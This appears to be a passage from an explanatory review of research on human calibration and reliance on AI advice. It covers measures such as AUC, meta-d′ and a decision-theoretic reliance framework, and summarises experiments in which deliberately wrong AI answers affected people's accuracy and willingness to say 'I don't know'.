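Psychologists call the ability to tell one's correct answers from one's wrong ones metacognitive sensitivity. A common measure, the area under the curve or AUC, applies the ranking measure of discernment to confidence. It is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Ben gave the higher rating to 35 of 60 correct answers and 15 of 40 wrong ones. If ties count as half, Ben's AUC is

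(35 × 25 + ½ × (35 × 15 + 25 × 25)) / (60 × 40) ≈ 0.60

Lowering every rating by 20 points would not change this figure, because AUC depends only on the order of the ratings. However, AUC tends to rise when a task gets easier. Meta-d′ ("meta-d-prime") is designed to allow for this. Ordinary d′ measures how well someone distinguishes two kinds of thing, such as true and false statements. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the same pattern of confidence ratings. If meta-d′ is lower than d′, the person's confidence ratings don't reflect some of the information behind their answers. Meta-d′ suits tasks with two options better than open-ended questions.

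These measures need many answers from each person. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval around an AUC of 0.60 extends about 0.18 either way with 40 answers, 0.11 with 100 and 0.06 with 400. With only 40 answers from Ben, a researcher could not tell whether he did better than chance. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) note that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 answers or more.

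Too few answers can also make a well-calibrated person look badly calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated person gives ten answers at 70% confidence, the share correct will still usually miss 70% by chance. The expected squared gap is 0.7 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.021, almost as large as Ben's real calibration error of 0.025. This bias is similar in two groups that give the same number of answers, but not if people in one group skip more questions.

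A study that only compares groups can use fewer answers per person and more people. But pooling everyone's answers into one curve can hide individual errors that cancel out. Suppose Ana and Dev each give the same number of answers with 70% confidence. If Ana is right 90% of the time and Dev 50%, their pooled accuracy is 70%, so they look perfectly calibrated. A mixed model reduces this problem.

### Confidence in the AI and in one's own answer

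Suppose the assistant internally assigns its answer, "Canberra", a 60% chance of being right. Dev gives that answer a 45% chance and is 55% sure of Dev's own answer, "Sydney". Over many questions, researchers can check the calibration of the AI's confidence in its answers, Dev's confidence in the AI's answers and Dev's confidence in Dev's own answers. A design feature may improve one of these and worsen another.

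Steyvers and colleagues compared how well the models' internal probabilities and people's judgments separated the models' correct answers from their wrong ones, in experiments with 301 people who each saw 40 questions. The internal probabilities did this fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The judgments of people who read the models' ordinary explanations had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations did not convey much of the information in those probabilities.

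People also overestimated how often the models were right, but the choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers picked questions to cover the range of model confidence evenly, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly, so someone used to a more accurate chatbot would look overconfident. The choice of questions is less likely to explain the low AUCs, since the models did much better on the same questions.

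People's AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations that had raised their confidence in the AI and 0.57 with a bare statement of the model's confidence. The statistical evidence moderately favours no difference between these scores.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an AI whose wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the responses where the two happened to match. People's calibration about the AI and their AUCs improved. The simulation may understate the benefit, because participants had seen wording unrelated to the model's confidence and had no reason to learn to trust it. A direct test would give one group matched wording from the start.

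Later experiments suggest the type of explanation matters less than how sure the AI seems. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's average confidence in their decisions was between 5.7 and 5.8 out of 7 whether they saw one of two types of explanation or none. It was slightly higher when the AI's certainty was high, though those cases may also have been easier. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the style of explanation substantially changed calibration, which differed more between the two datasets people worked on. Neither result settles whether length has an effect.

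Showing people how uncertain an AI is can also change their confidence in their own answers. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, a single uncertainty score for each AI response lowered people's confidence in their final answers from 4.25 to 4.09 on a five-point scale. People were more confident when the AI was right than when it was wrong, but the displays did not detectably change that difference. The displays seem to have made people less confident overall without making their confidence a better guide to whether the AI was right.

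### A cautious AI that improved people's calibration

According to Koch, an experiment by Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed, even after the AI was gone. This could help overconfident people if the AI expresses less confidence than they do. Hegeman and colleagues tested the idea with 300 novices, who judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer.

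Everyone first judged 100 cells and learned the correct answer after each. They then judged 100 more and saw an AI's prediction after each one instead. Finally, they judged new cells with no AI and no feedback, for a chance of a $4 bonus that depended on their Brier score. The AI was about 94% accurate for everyone, but the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three displays:

- Original: the AI's own probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system because it had learned from human probability judgments.
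- Recalibrated: the same predictions with probabilities adjusted to match the AI's accuracy, so that most were below 10% or above 90%.
- Categorical: only "blast" or "non-blast".

The next table compares people's judgments before they saw the AI with their judgments after it was gone.

| Display | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution | Cells classified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.063 → 0.041 | 0.058 → 0.068 | 70% → 74% |
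| Recalibrated | 0.062 → 0.068 | 0.059 → 0.061 | 69% → 72% |
| Categorical | 0.067 → 0.067 | 0.047 → 0.052 | 67% → 70% |

Only the cautious display improved people's calibration, even though the AI's own calibration error was larger with that display (0.036) than with the recalibrated one (0.005). The improvement is large enough to matter. Half the cells were blasts, so someone who answered 50% every time would have a Brier score of 0.25. People who saw the cautious display scored roughly 0.22, while the other two groups scored about 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%.

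To describe the kind of error people made, Hegeman and colleagues fitted the equation

log-odds of the true frequency = α × log-odds of the stated probability + β

where log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). An α below 1 means that people's probabilities are too extreme, and β captures a general tendency to guess too high or too low. In the cautious group α rose from 0.29 to 0.55. If β is zero, a cell that people call 90% likely to be a blast is one about 65% of the time at the lower value and 77% at the higher one.

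People seem to have learned to be less certain in general rather than which cells to be uncertain about. Resolution rose in the cautious group, but not clearly more than in the others. Its gain exceeded the categorical group's by 0.006 (interval −0.003 to 0.014). The upper end is about a quarter of the cautious group's starting resolution, so the experiment cannot rule out a modest extra gain.

The cautious display's probabilities were both less extreme and more varied than the recalibrated display's. A fourth group that saw only 25% or 75% would show whether caution alone is enough. The test took place in the same session, so the benefit may not last. A cautious AI would also probably worsen the calibration of underconfident people.

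### Learning to correct an AI's confidence

Miscalibrated AI confidence does less damage if users learn to adjust for it. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can do this, with 200 participants over 50 trials. Participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI judged to have the most dots and how confident it was. They said whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The dot counts were actually equal, so participants could do better than chance only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

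The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four patterns of AI confidence, including a reversed one in which the AI was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident. The AI was right half the time in all four.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

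People corrected for overconfidence and underconfidence about equally well. The reversed pattern was much harder to correct for. In that group, 44% of people were still at or below 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

These conditions were unusually good for learning. An ideal observer could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time from its confidence alone, so its confidence was much more informative than that of the language models Steyvers and colleagues tested. Ordinary users also seldom find out immediately whether an answer was right. The experiment measured people's calibration about the AI, so it does not show whether they became better calibrated about themselves.

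### Saying "I don't know"

Knowing that an AI is probably wrong does not tell someone the right answer. In the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, matched wording helped people recognise likely errors but did not make their own answers more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time. The sensible response may be to give no answer, but participants had to choose one.

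As with skipping a question, whether people should say "I don't know" depends on the payoffs. If a correct answer earns as much as a wrong one loses, people should answer when they are more than 50% sure. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, they might as well guess.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. The researchers asked each person six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and let them decline to answer any of them. They chose questions that the AI model Step 3.5 Flash nearly always got wrong, and randomly assigned people to answer with or without its advice.

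In Experiment 1a, people could ask the live model the questions, but it failed to respond to about 10% of requests. The later experiments used stored replies to avoid these failures. People chose whether to see the advice, except in Experiment 4, where it appeared automatically. Experiments 2 to 4 also randomly assigned some people to gain 10 cents for each correct answer and lose 10 cents for each wrong one. The table shows percentages of all questions asked.

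| Experiment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
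| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every experiment. Guessing more often cannot by itself lower the share of questions people get right, so the advice must also have led people to answer some questions wrongly that they would otherwise have answered correctly.

In Experiment 2, people rated their confidence from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. If the ratings are read as probabilities, people were overconfident by about 2 points without AI and about 66 points with it. These averages do not show whether people were less confident in their wrong answers than in their correct ones.

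Financial incentives helped somewhat. In Experiment 3, they reduced the number of times people asked for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and made people with AI more accurate and more likely to withhold judgment. Even so, under the payment rule, the average person in that experiment would have lost about 36 cents with AI and 3 cents without it.

In Experiment 3, money did not raise the share of questions that people without AI answered correctly. But they withheld judgment more often, so the share of correct answers among those they gave rose from about 41% to 45%. Reporting only accuracy over all questions would miss this improvement.

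Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered the prediction that money would increase withholding less when AI was available. The interaction was not significant in any of the three experiments, and they conclude that AI and money acted largely independently. That conclusion depends on whether the increase is measured in percentage points or as a proportion. In Experiment 3, money raised withholding by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 points with it, but proportionally, withholding rose by less than a third without AI and more than fourfold with it.

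### What advice that was nearly always wrong can show

The AI's advice was very poor because the researchers chose questions that would make it fail. The experiments therefore show that people's willingness to say "I don't know" does not reliably protect them from wrong AI advice, but not that access to AI makes people less accurate in general. Newer models the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the questions correctly.

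Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. The tool was unreliable, but participants got no feedback showing them this, and someone whose usual chatbot is right about films most of the time could reasonably expect this one to be right too. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same fall in how often people withheld judgment would be an improvement. The experiments also had no group that got wrong answers from a person or a web page, so the effect may not be specific to AI.

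A better test of judgment would mix correct and wrong advice and give people some way to tell them apart, such as the invented assistant's "not sure" label. The researcher could then compare how often people say "I don't know" with and without a label on the advice.

Asking people "how confident are you in your answer?" may push them to give an answer instead of withholding judgment. Without AI or money, people withheld on 17% of questions in Experiment 2, which asked for confidence after every question, and on 32% in Experiment 3, which did not. The experiments used separate samples, so this comparison is not randomised. A researcher can test this by asking a randomly chosen half of the participants for confidence ratings and comparing how often the two halves say "I don't know".

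## Measuring reliance on AI advice

To measure how much people rely on an AI, researchers usually record a person's first answer, then the AI's advice, then the person's final answer. If Dev, asked for Australia's capital, first answers "Sydney" and then switches to the AI's answer, "Canberra", Dev has relied on the AI. If Dev had said "Canberra" from the start, the same final answer would not show reliance.

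The most common measures use different parts of this sequence.

| Measure | Definition | Main flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement rate | Share of final answers that match the AI's | Includes answers people would have given anyway |
| Switching rate, or reliance level | Share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer | Treats good and bad switches alike |
| Weight of advice | (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate) | Ignores accuracy, and the average can hide two kinds of people |
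| Acceptance of correct advice and of wrong advice | Shares of the AI's correct and wrong answers that people submit | Judges people by outcomes they may have had no way to foresee |

Suppose Ana and Ben each end up agreeing with the AI on 80 questions out of 100. Ana's first answers already matched the AI's on those 80, and she never switched to the AI's answer. Ben's first answers matched on 50, and he switched on 30 of the other 50. Their agreement rates are equal, but Ana's reliance level is 0% and Ben's is 60%.

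Weight of advice measures how far people move a numerical estimate toward the advice they receive, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If Dev first guesses that Canberra has 300,000 people, the AI says 480,000 and Dev settles on 420,000, the weight is 120,000 / 180,000, or about 0.67. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway to the AI's figure, or that half the people adopted it and the rest ignored it. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and erratic when the two are close.

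### Asking for a first answer

Few people write down their own answer before they consult a chatbot, so asking participants for one may change the behaviour researchers want to measure. People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to drop it, or the extra thought may help them notice that the AI is wrong. The practice is nonetheless standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately, and 20 of them asked for a first answer.

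Instead of asking participants for a first answer, researchers can compare them with a group that answers without AI. Suppose the AI recommends "Canberra", and 40% of people give that answer without AI and 76% with it. About 60% would have disagreed with the AI, and 36% switched to its answer, so the reliance level is 36 / 60 = 60%. This assumes that the advice doesn't put off anyone who would have said "Canberra" anyway. The method also measures reliance only for the group, because the researcher can't tell which people switched. A researcher who needs individual first answers can request them from a random half of the participants, then compare the two halves' final answers to see whether asking made a difference.

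### Why trust ratings do not measure reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so a person can have either without the other. Someone may distrust a system at work but have to use it, or trust a chatbot and still check everything it writes. Ratings of how much people feel they rely on an AI, like those in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, are self-reports rather than observations of behaviour.

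Even when trust predicts reliance, it does not show whether the reliance was wise. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions after seeing a chatbot's answer, which was correct for three and wrong for three. People who expressed more trust in chatbots agreed more with both the correct and the wrong answers. Over all six questions, trust had no detectable relationship with accuracy. The researchers asked about trust after the task, so the task may have influenced the ratings.

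### Separating how much people rely from how well they choose

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish following an AI too often or too rarely from following it on the wrong occasions. They argue that the definition of appropriate reliance researchers often use, accepting the AI's correct answers and rejecting its wrong ones, mixes up these two problems. Their framework separates them by treating each disagreement as a decision problem in which the person picks either their own first answer or the AI's.

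The framework compares four scores:

- The rational baseline, R₀, is the better of two fixed policies: always following the AI, or always keeping one's own answer.
- The rational benchmark, R, is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information to choose between the two answers each time.
- Rᵐ is the best score anyone could get at the reliance level that the real person showed.
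- B is the real person's score.

The person's shortfall from the benchmark then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. Dividing both by R − R₀ expresses them as multiples of the most a person could gain by choosing case by case whether to follow the AI.

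Suppose users of the invented assistant disagree with it on 100 yes-or-no questions. Of its 60 unlabelled answers, 54 are right. Of the 40 it labels "not sure", 16 are right. Each question has only two options, so the user is right whenever the assistant is wrong. Always following the assistant gives 54 + 16 = 70 correct answers and never following it gives 30, so the baseline is the higher of the two, 70. Following only the unlabelled answers gives 54 + 24 = 78, which is the benchmark. This means following the assistant on 60 of the 100 questions, so the ideal reliance level is 60%.

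| What the user does | Reliance level | Correct answers | Best possible at that level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows unlabelled answers only | 60% | 78 | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 70 | 70 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows 80% at random | 80% | 62 | 74 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Follows 60% at random | 60% | 54 | 78 | 0 | 3 |

Someone who follows the AI on a random 60% of questions gets 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54 right. Their reliance level is ideal, so they lose all 24 answers by failing to tell good advice from bad. People who follow the AI on a random 80% of questions rely on it too much, yet they get more answers right. A company that saw only reliance levels might try to make these users more sceptical, which would lower their scores if they still chose at random when to follow the AI.

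The table also shows the problem with judging each decision by its outcome. The ideal user accepts 6 wrong answers, which are over-reliance by the usual definition, and rejects 16 correct ones, which are under-reliance. Yet nobody with the same information could expect to do better.

### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three earlier experiments. In the first, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained almost nothing by sometimes overruling the AI, so the benchmark was barely above the baseline. Guo and colleagues conclude that the task was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI do better together.

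The second experiment, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, used multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Explanations had not improved participants' results, and Bansal's team suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their results very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Helping people recognise the AI's likely errors might therefore have improved their results a lot, whereas lowering their general trust in it would have made little difference.

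In the third experiment, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had people predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction along with the case, and others made their own prediction before seeing it. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer may therefore change how often people follow advice without making them better at judging it. This evidence is fairly weak, because calculating the losses for people who saw the AI's prediction at once requires an estimate of what they would have answered without it.

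### What the framework assumes

The framework assumes that people form their own opinion, look at the advice and then choose one of the two. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover people who combine the two estimates, or whom the AI prompts to think of a third answer. They also point out that discrimination loss can come from misjudging the AI or from misjudging oneself, and that the two would need different remedies.

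The benchmark is also fair only to users who know how often labelled and unlabelled answers are right. A newcomer may have a high discrimination loss only because nobody explained the label.

Estimating the benchmark is difficult too. If every question is different, a researcher who estimates it from the results can end up assuming that the ideal user knows every answer. In the example, that would raise the benchmark from 78 to 100 and the ideal reliance level from 60% to 70%. The person who followed 60% at random would then appear to rely on the AI too little. Guo and colleagues estimated the benchmark this way for their main results, but reached the same conclusions with a more cautious method that groups similar questions.

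Finally, the losses are a poor way to compare an assistant that has labels with one that doesn't. Without labels, and with no other clue to which answers are wrong, the best policy would be to follow the AI every time. The benchmark would then equal the baseline of 70, so both formulas would divide by zero. The maker should compare the number of correct answers instead.

For many experiments, the better measures are how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice, although the hindsight problem still applies. Calculating these two shares doesn't require a model of an ideal user, and readers can judge for themselves how much each kind of mistake matters. The framework becomes useful for studying why people fall short of the ideal and what might help them.

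### How far definitions differ

Raees and Papangelis found three competing views of appropriate reliance in the 22 experiments, so the same behaviour can have quite different names depending on the view. Ten experiments used the "traditional" view, which compares the final answer with the advice. Another ten used the "appropriateness" view, which counts only cases where either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both. Two used the "dominance" view, which is based on whether the technology's influence helped or harmed.

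| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

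Taking good advice that corrects a mistake is "appropriate reliance" to one research group and "beneficial over-reliance" to another.

Formulas for over-reliance also use different denominators. The user who follows 60% of answers at random accepts 18 of the AI's 30 wrong answers, so their over-reliance rate is 60% as a share of wrong answers. The formula that Raees and Papangelis give divides the 18 by all 100 disagreements, so the rate is 18%. In the framework of Guo and colleagues, the same user does not over-rely at all, because their reliance level is ideal. A reader cannot compare "over-reliance" across studies without checking the formula.

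Researchers can avoid most of this confusion by publishing how many times each combination of first answer, advice and final answer occurred, with and without the feature. Anyone can then calculate whichever measure they prefer.

### Varying the AI's correctness separately from the feature

Suppose people accept 80% of unlabelled answers and 50% of labelled ones. The label may account for only part of this 30-point gap, because labelled answers are wrong more often and some of them probably look wrong. If a control group sees the same answers without labels and accepts 60% of the ones that would have been labelled, the label lowers acceptance of those answers by only 10 points.

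Question difficulty causes a similar problem. AIs make more mistakes on hard questions, and people also rely more on advice when answering them. People may therefore accept many wrong answers because they don't know the right ones, rather than because they are careless.

The solution is to prepare a correct and a wrong answer to every question and randomly choose which one each participant sees. To test the label, the researcher can add it to a random 60% of the wrong answers and a random 10% of the correct ones. The label remains informative, but the wrong answers that get it are chosen at random, so comparing labelled with unlabelled wrong answers is fair. This design is somewhat less realistic, because prepared errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and experiments often make the AI wrong half the time, far more than users would normally expect.

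### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) varied whether an AI's response was correct, whether it included an explanation and whether it included links to sources. Each of 308 Americans answered eight factual questions with two options, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question they saw one response from a fictional AI called Theta, and across the eight questions each person saw every combination of the three factors. The researchers did not tell people whether their answers were right.

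The first two columns of figures are the published results. The last two are calculations of how many questions people would get right with an AI of a given accuracy, if they responded to it in the same way.

| Response | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Score if AI is right 50% of the time | Score if AI is right 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
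| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

On average, explanations raised agreement with correct answers by about 9 points and with wrong ones by about 7, so they mostly made people follow the AI more. Sources raised agreement with correct answers by about 4 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by about 8, so they helped people tell the two apart. Sources alone give the highest score when the AI is wrong half the time, but adding an explanation is better when the AI is much more accurate.

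In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right, so many participants would have picked the wrong answer without any AI. The researchers didn't collect participants' answers before showing them the AI's, so we can't tell how much of the 78.2% agreement was reliance. This is less of a problem for the differences between rows, because the researchers randomly assigned which response each person saw for each question.

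The sources were real and mostly accurate, unlike some links that chatbots give. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. But the people who opened sources chose to do so, and may have been more careful in general.

Kim and colleagues also looked at explanations that contradicted themselves. In one, the AI answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, a share of about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it did not. The contradictions occurred naturally, in the explanations for 3 of the 12 wrong answers, so people may have agreed less because those three questions were easier. A follow-up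 could randomly assign people to see the same explanation with or without a contradiction.

### A warm tone with the same content

Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a neutral or a warm chatbot. The warm chatbot's first answer was the neutral chatbot's, restyled with emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!", so it was no less accurate. By contrast, the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm gave less accurate answers. Participants could ask the chatbot follow-up questions and search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

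The warm tone multiplied the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer by 2.1 (p = .030) and the odds that they would agree with a correct answer by 1.9 (p = .057). Yazan and colleagues emphasise the first result because the second was not significant, but the two effects are almost the same size, and they report no test of whether the effects differ. The simplest reading is that warmth made people somewhat more likely to agree with anything the chatbot said. Warmth had no detectable effect on accuracy.

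Two choices in the analysis make even this uncertain. The statistical model adjusted for how confident people felt and how many pages they visited, which can bias the estimate if warmth affects either. The researchers also excluded people who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. An exclusion rule should not depend on the outcome, and the people this one removed may have been those who relied on the chatbot most rather than careless participants.

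In the browsing records, 82 of the 199 participants visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 did so for none, so an average number of checks per person would describe hardly any of them.

### An AI that became unreliable

People may stop checking an AI assistant's answers because it has been right so far. Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026) tested what happens if the assistant then gives wrong answers in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*. In each of three rounds, 917 people answered three questions about news or history and could watch videos that contained the answers. The researchers randomly assigned them to have no AI, a helpful AI that had processed the videos, or an AI that was helpful for two rounds and gave plausible wrong answers in the third.

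In the third round, people who had the deceptive AI and had not watched the relevant part of the video got about 20% of questions right. Those who had watched it scored 5 to 9 points below similar people without AI. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 in every group.

People chose whether to watch the video, and having an AI changed who did, so only a comparison of whole groups is fair. People without AI watched the relevant part for about three quarters of the questions. People with AI asked the assistant and watched none of the video for 42% of them. For longer videos, a rough calculation from the published figures puts third-round accuracy at a little over 40% with the deceptive AI and over 70% without AI. The harm is large on either comparison.

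Some people did become suspicious. For short videos, people asked the AI and then checked the video on 7.9% of questions with the helpful AI and 15.7% with the deceptive one. For longer videos, the figures were 9.9% and 13.8%.

Møller and colleagues stress that the result reflects trust people had built up while the AI was reliable. No group had a deceptive AI from the start, so the experiment cannot show how much the two reliable rounds affected the result. A later study could randomize the round in which the AI becomes deceptive.

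### How people learn what an AI is good at

Relying on an AI that has been right before is reasonable up to a point. If p₀ is a person's initial estimate of the AI's accuracy, and S is how many observations that estimate is worth to them, then by Bayes' rule their estimate after c correct and f wrong answers should be

(S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

Suppose someone starts by assuming that an AI's answers have a 50% chance of being correct, and gives that guess the weight of two observations. If they check six answers and all are correct, their estimate should rise to (1 + 6) / (2 + 6), or about 88%. They may then be sensible not to check the seventh answer, even if it turns out to be wrong.

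In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) compared people's estimates with this formula. Their 240 participants used one simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. On every trial they saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was right and estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future. On average, their estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula implies. With S = 10, for example, an estimate of 70% should fall to about 64% after the AI makes a mistake, but a typical participant's would fall to about 67%.

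That average combines reports that changed with a larger number that didn't. In a reanalysis of the same data, *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that 67.3% of the reported changes were exactly zero. Among the reports that did change, the estimated rate of updating was 95% of the Bayesian rate, compared with 49% overall. Selecting only the reports that changed raises the estimate, so the 95% figure doesn't prove that people learn almost perfectly when they pay attention. Some of the zeros may also hide real learning. At S = 10, a correct answer should raise a 70% estimate by less than 3 points, so someone who rounds to the nearest 10 would report no change. Asking after every five answers instead of every one would make real learning easier to detect.

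Beliefs about the AI also carried over from one task to the next. People whose final estimate for one task was 10 points higher began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues expected rational users to start afresh, but some carry-over makes sense if an AI that is good at one task tends to be good at others. Part of the association could also come from a general habit of giving high or low ratings. A stronger test would randomly give some people a more accurate AI in the first task, then compare the groups' starting estimates in the second. If beliefs do carry over, the invented assistant's mistakes in trivia could make people reject its medical answers, and a trial using only one type of question would miss this effect.

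People who thought the AI was more accurate were more likely to use its answers. The paper is inconsistent about whether self-confidence also mattered. According to the abstract, self-confidence reduced reliance when beliefs were held constant, but according to the introduction, it did not predict reliance after accounting for beliefs. The researchers did not randomly assign beliefs, so a general liking for AI could explain both the high accuracy estimates and the reliance. To test whether beliefs drive reliance, an experiment could randomly assign half the participants to see the AI's mistakes early and the other half to see them late. Halfway through, the groups would hold different beliefs about the same AI, and the researcher could give both the same next question and compare how many people adopt the AI's answer.

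## Measuring reasoning during AI use and after the AI is removed

A correct answer reached with AI is weak evidence of good reasoning. Suppose Ana and Dev both ask an AI assistant for Australia's capital and answer "Canberra". Ana checked the answer in an encyclopaedia, while Dev copied it. They get the same score, but Ana would probably have scored higher if the assistant had been wrong. Researchers can learn more by having the AI give wrong answers at random, by recording how people work, or by testing people without the AI.

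Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, randomised whether the AI gave correct answers. Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made GPT-4o give either the correct answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation.

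People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with AI solved 71.0% when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answers with minimal scrutiny.

The 79.8% includes people who would have given the tempting answer anyway. An AI that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy across all puzzles by 14.3 percentage points compared with no AI. People consulted it in 52.8% of cases. If it affected only those cases, it lowered accuracy in them by about 27 points, which is still a large effect.

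People's answers also don't show how carefully they scrutinized the AI's output. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender, so someone who worked through the puzzle and found the AI's explanation convincing would be in the same category as someone who copied the answer.

In the third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group. But they also did much better on a puzzle without AI (64.2% against 42.4%). When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 18.7 points lower than without AI, compared with 11.7 points lower in the control group. That difference could easily be due to chance, but these results provide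 no evidence that money and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice, and they may just have made people try harder at everything.

### What process measures miss

To find out how people reached an answer, researchers have to observe them at work. Each of the usual measures can mislead.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources checked | Whether people looked beyond the AI's answer | Whether they understood what they opened |
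| Questions asked | Doubt or curiosity | Whether the AI prompted the questions |
| Alternatives considered | Whether people weighed more than one answer | Alternatives they never wrote down |
| Time | Effort | Whether a slow answer reflects care, confusion or a distraction |
| Edits | How much of the AI's text people changed | Whether the changes improved it |
| Spoken reasoning | The steps people can put into words | Quick, intuitive steps; speaking may also change how people think |
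| Written arguments | Use of evidence and replies to objections | Whether the person or the AI came up with the argument |

Message counts are particularly hard to interpret when the feature being tested changes the conversation. *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025) compared a Socratic chatbot for teachers, which asked reflective questions, with one that gave longer narrative answers. Teachers sent an average of 10.0 messages to the Socratic chatbot and 4.2 to the other. A chatbot that asks questions will naturally get more replies, so the difference shows that the design worked as intended but not that the teachers thought more deeply.

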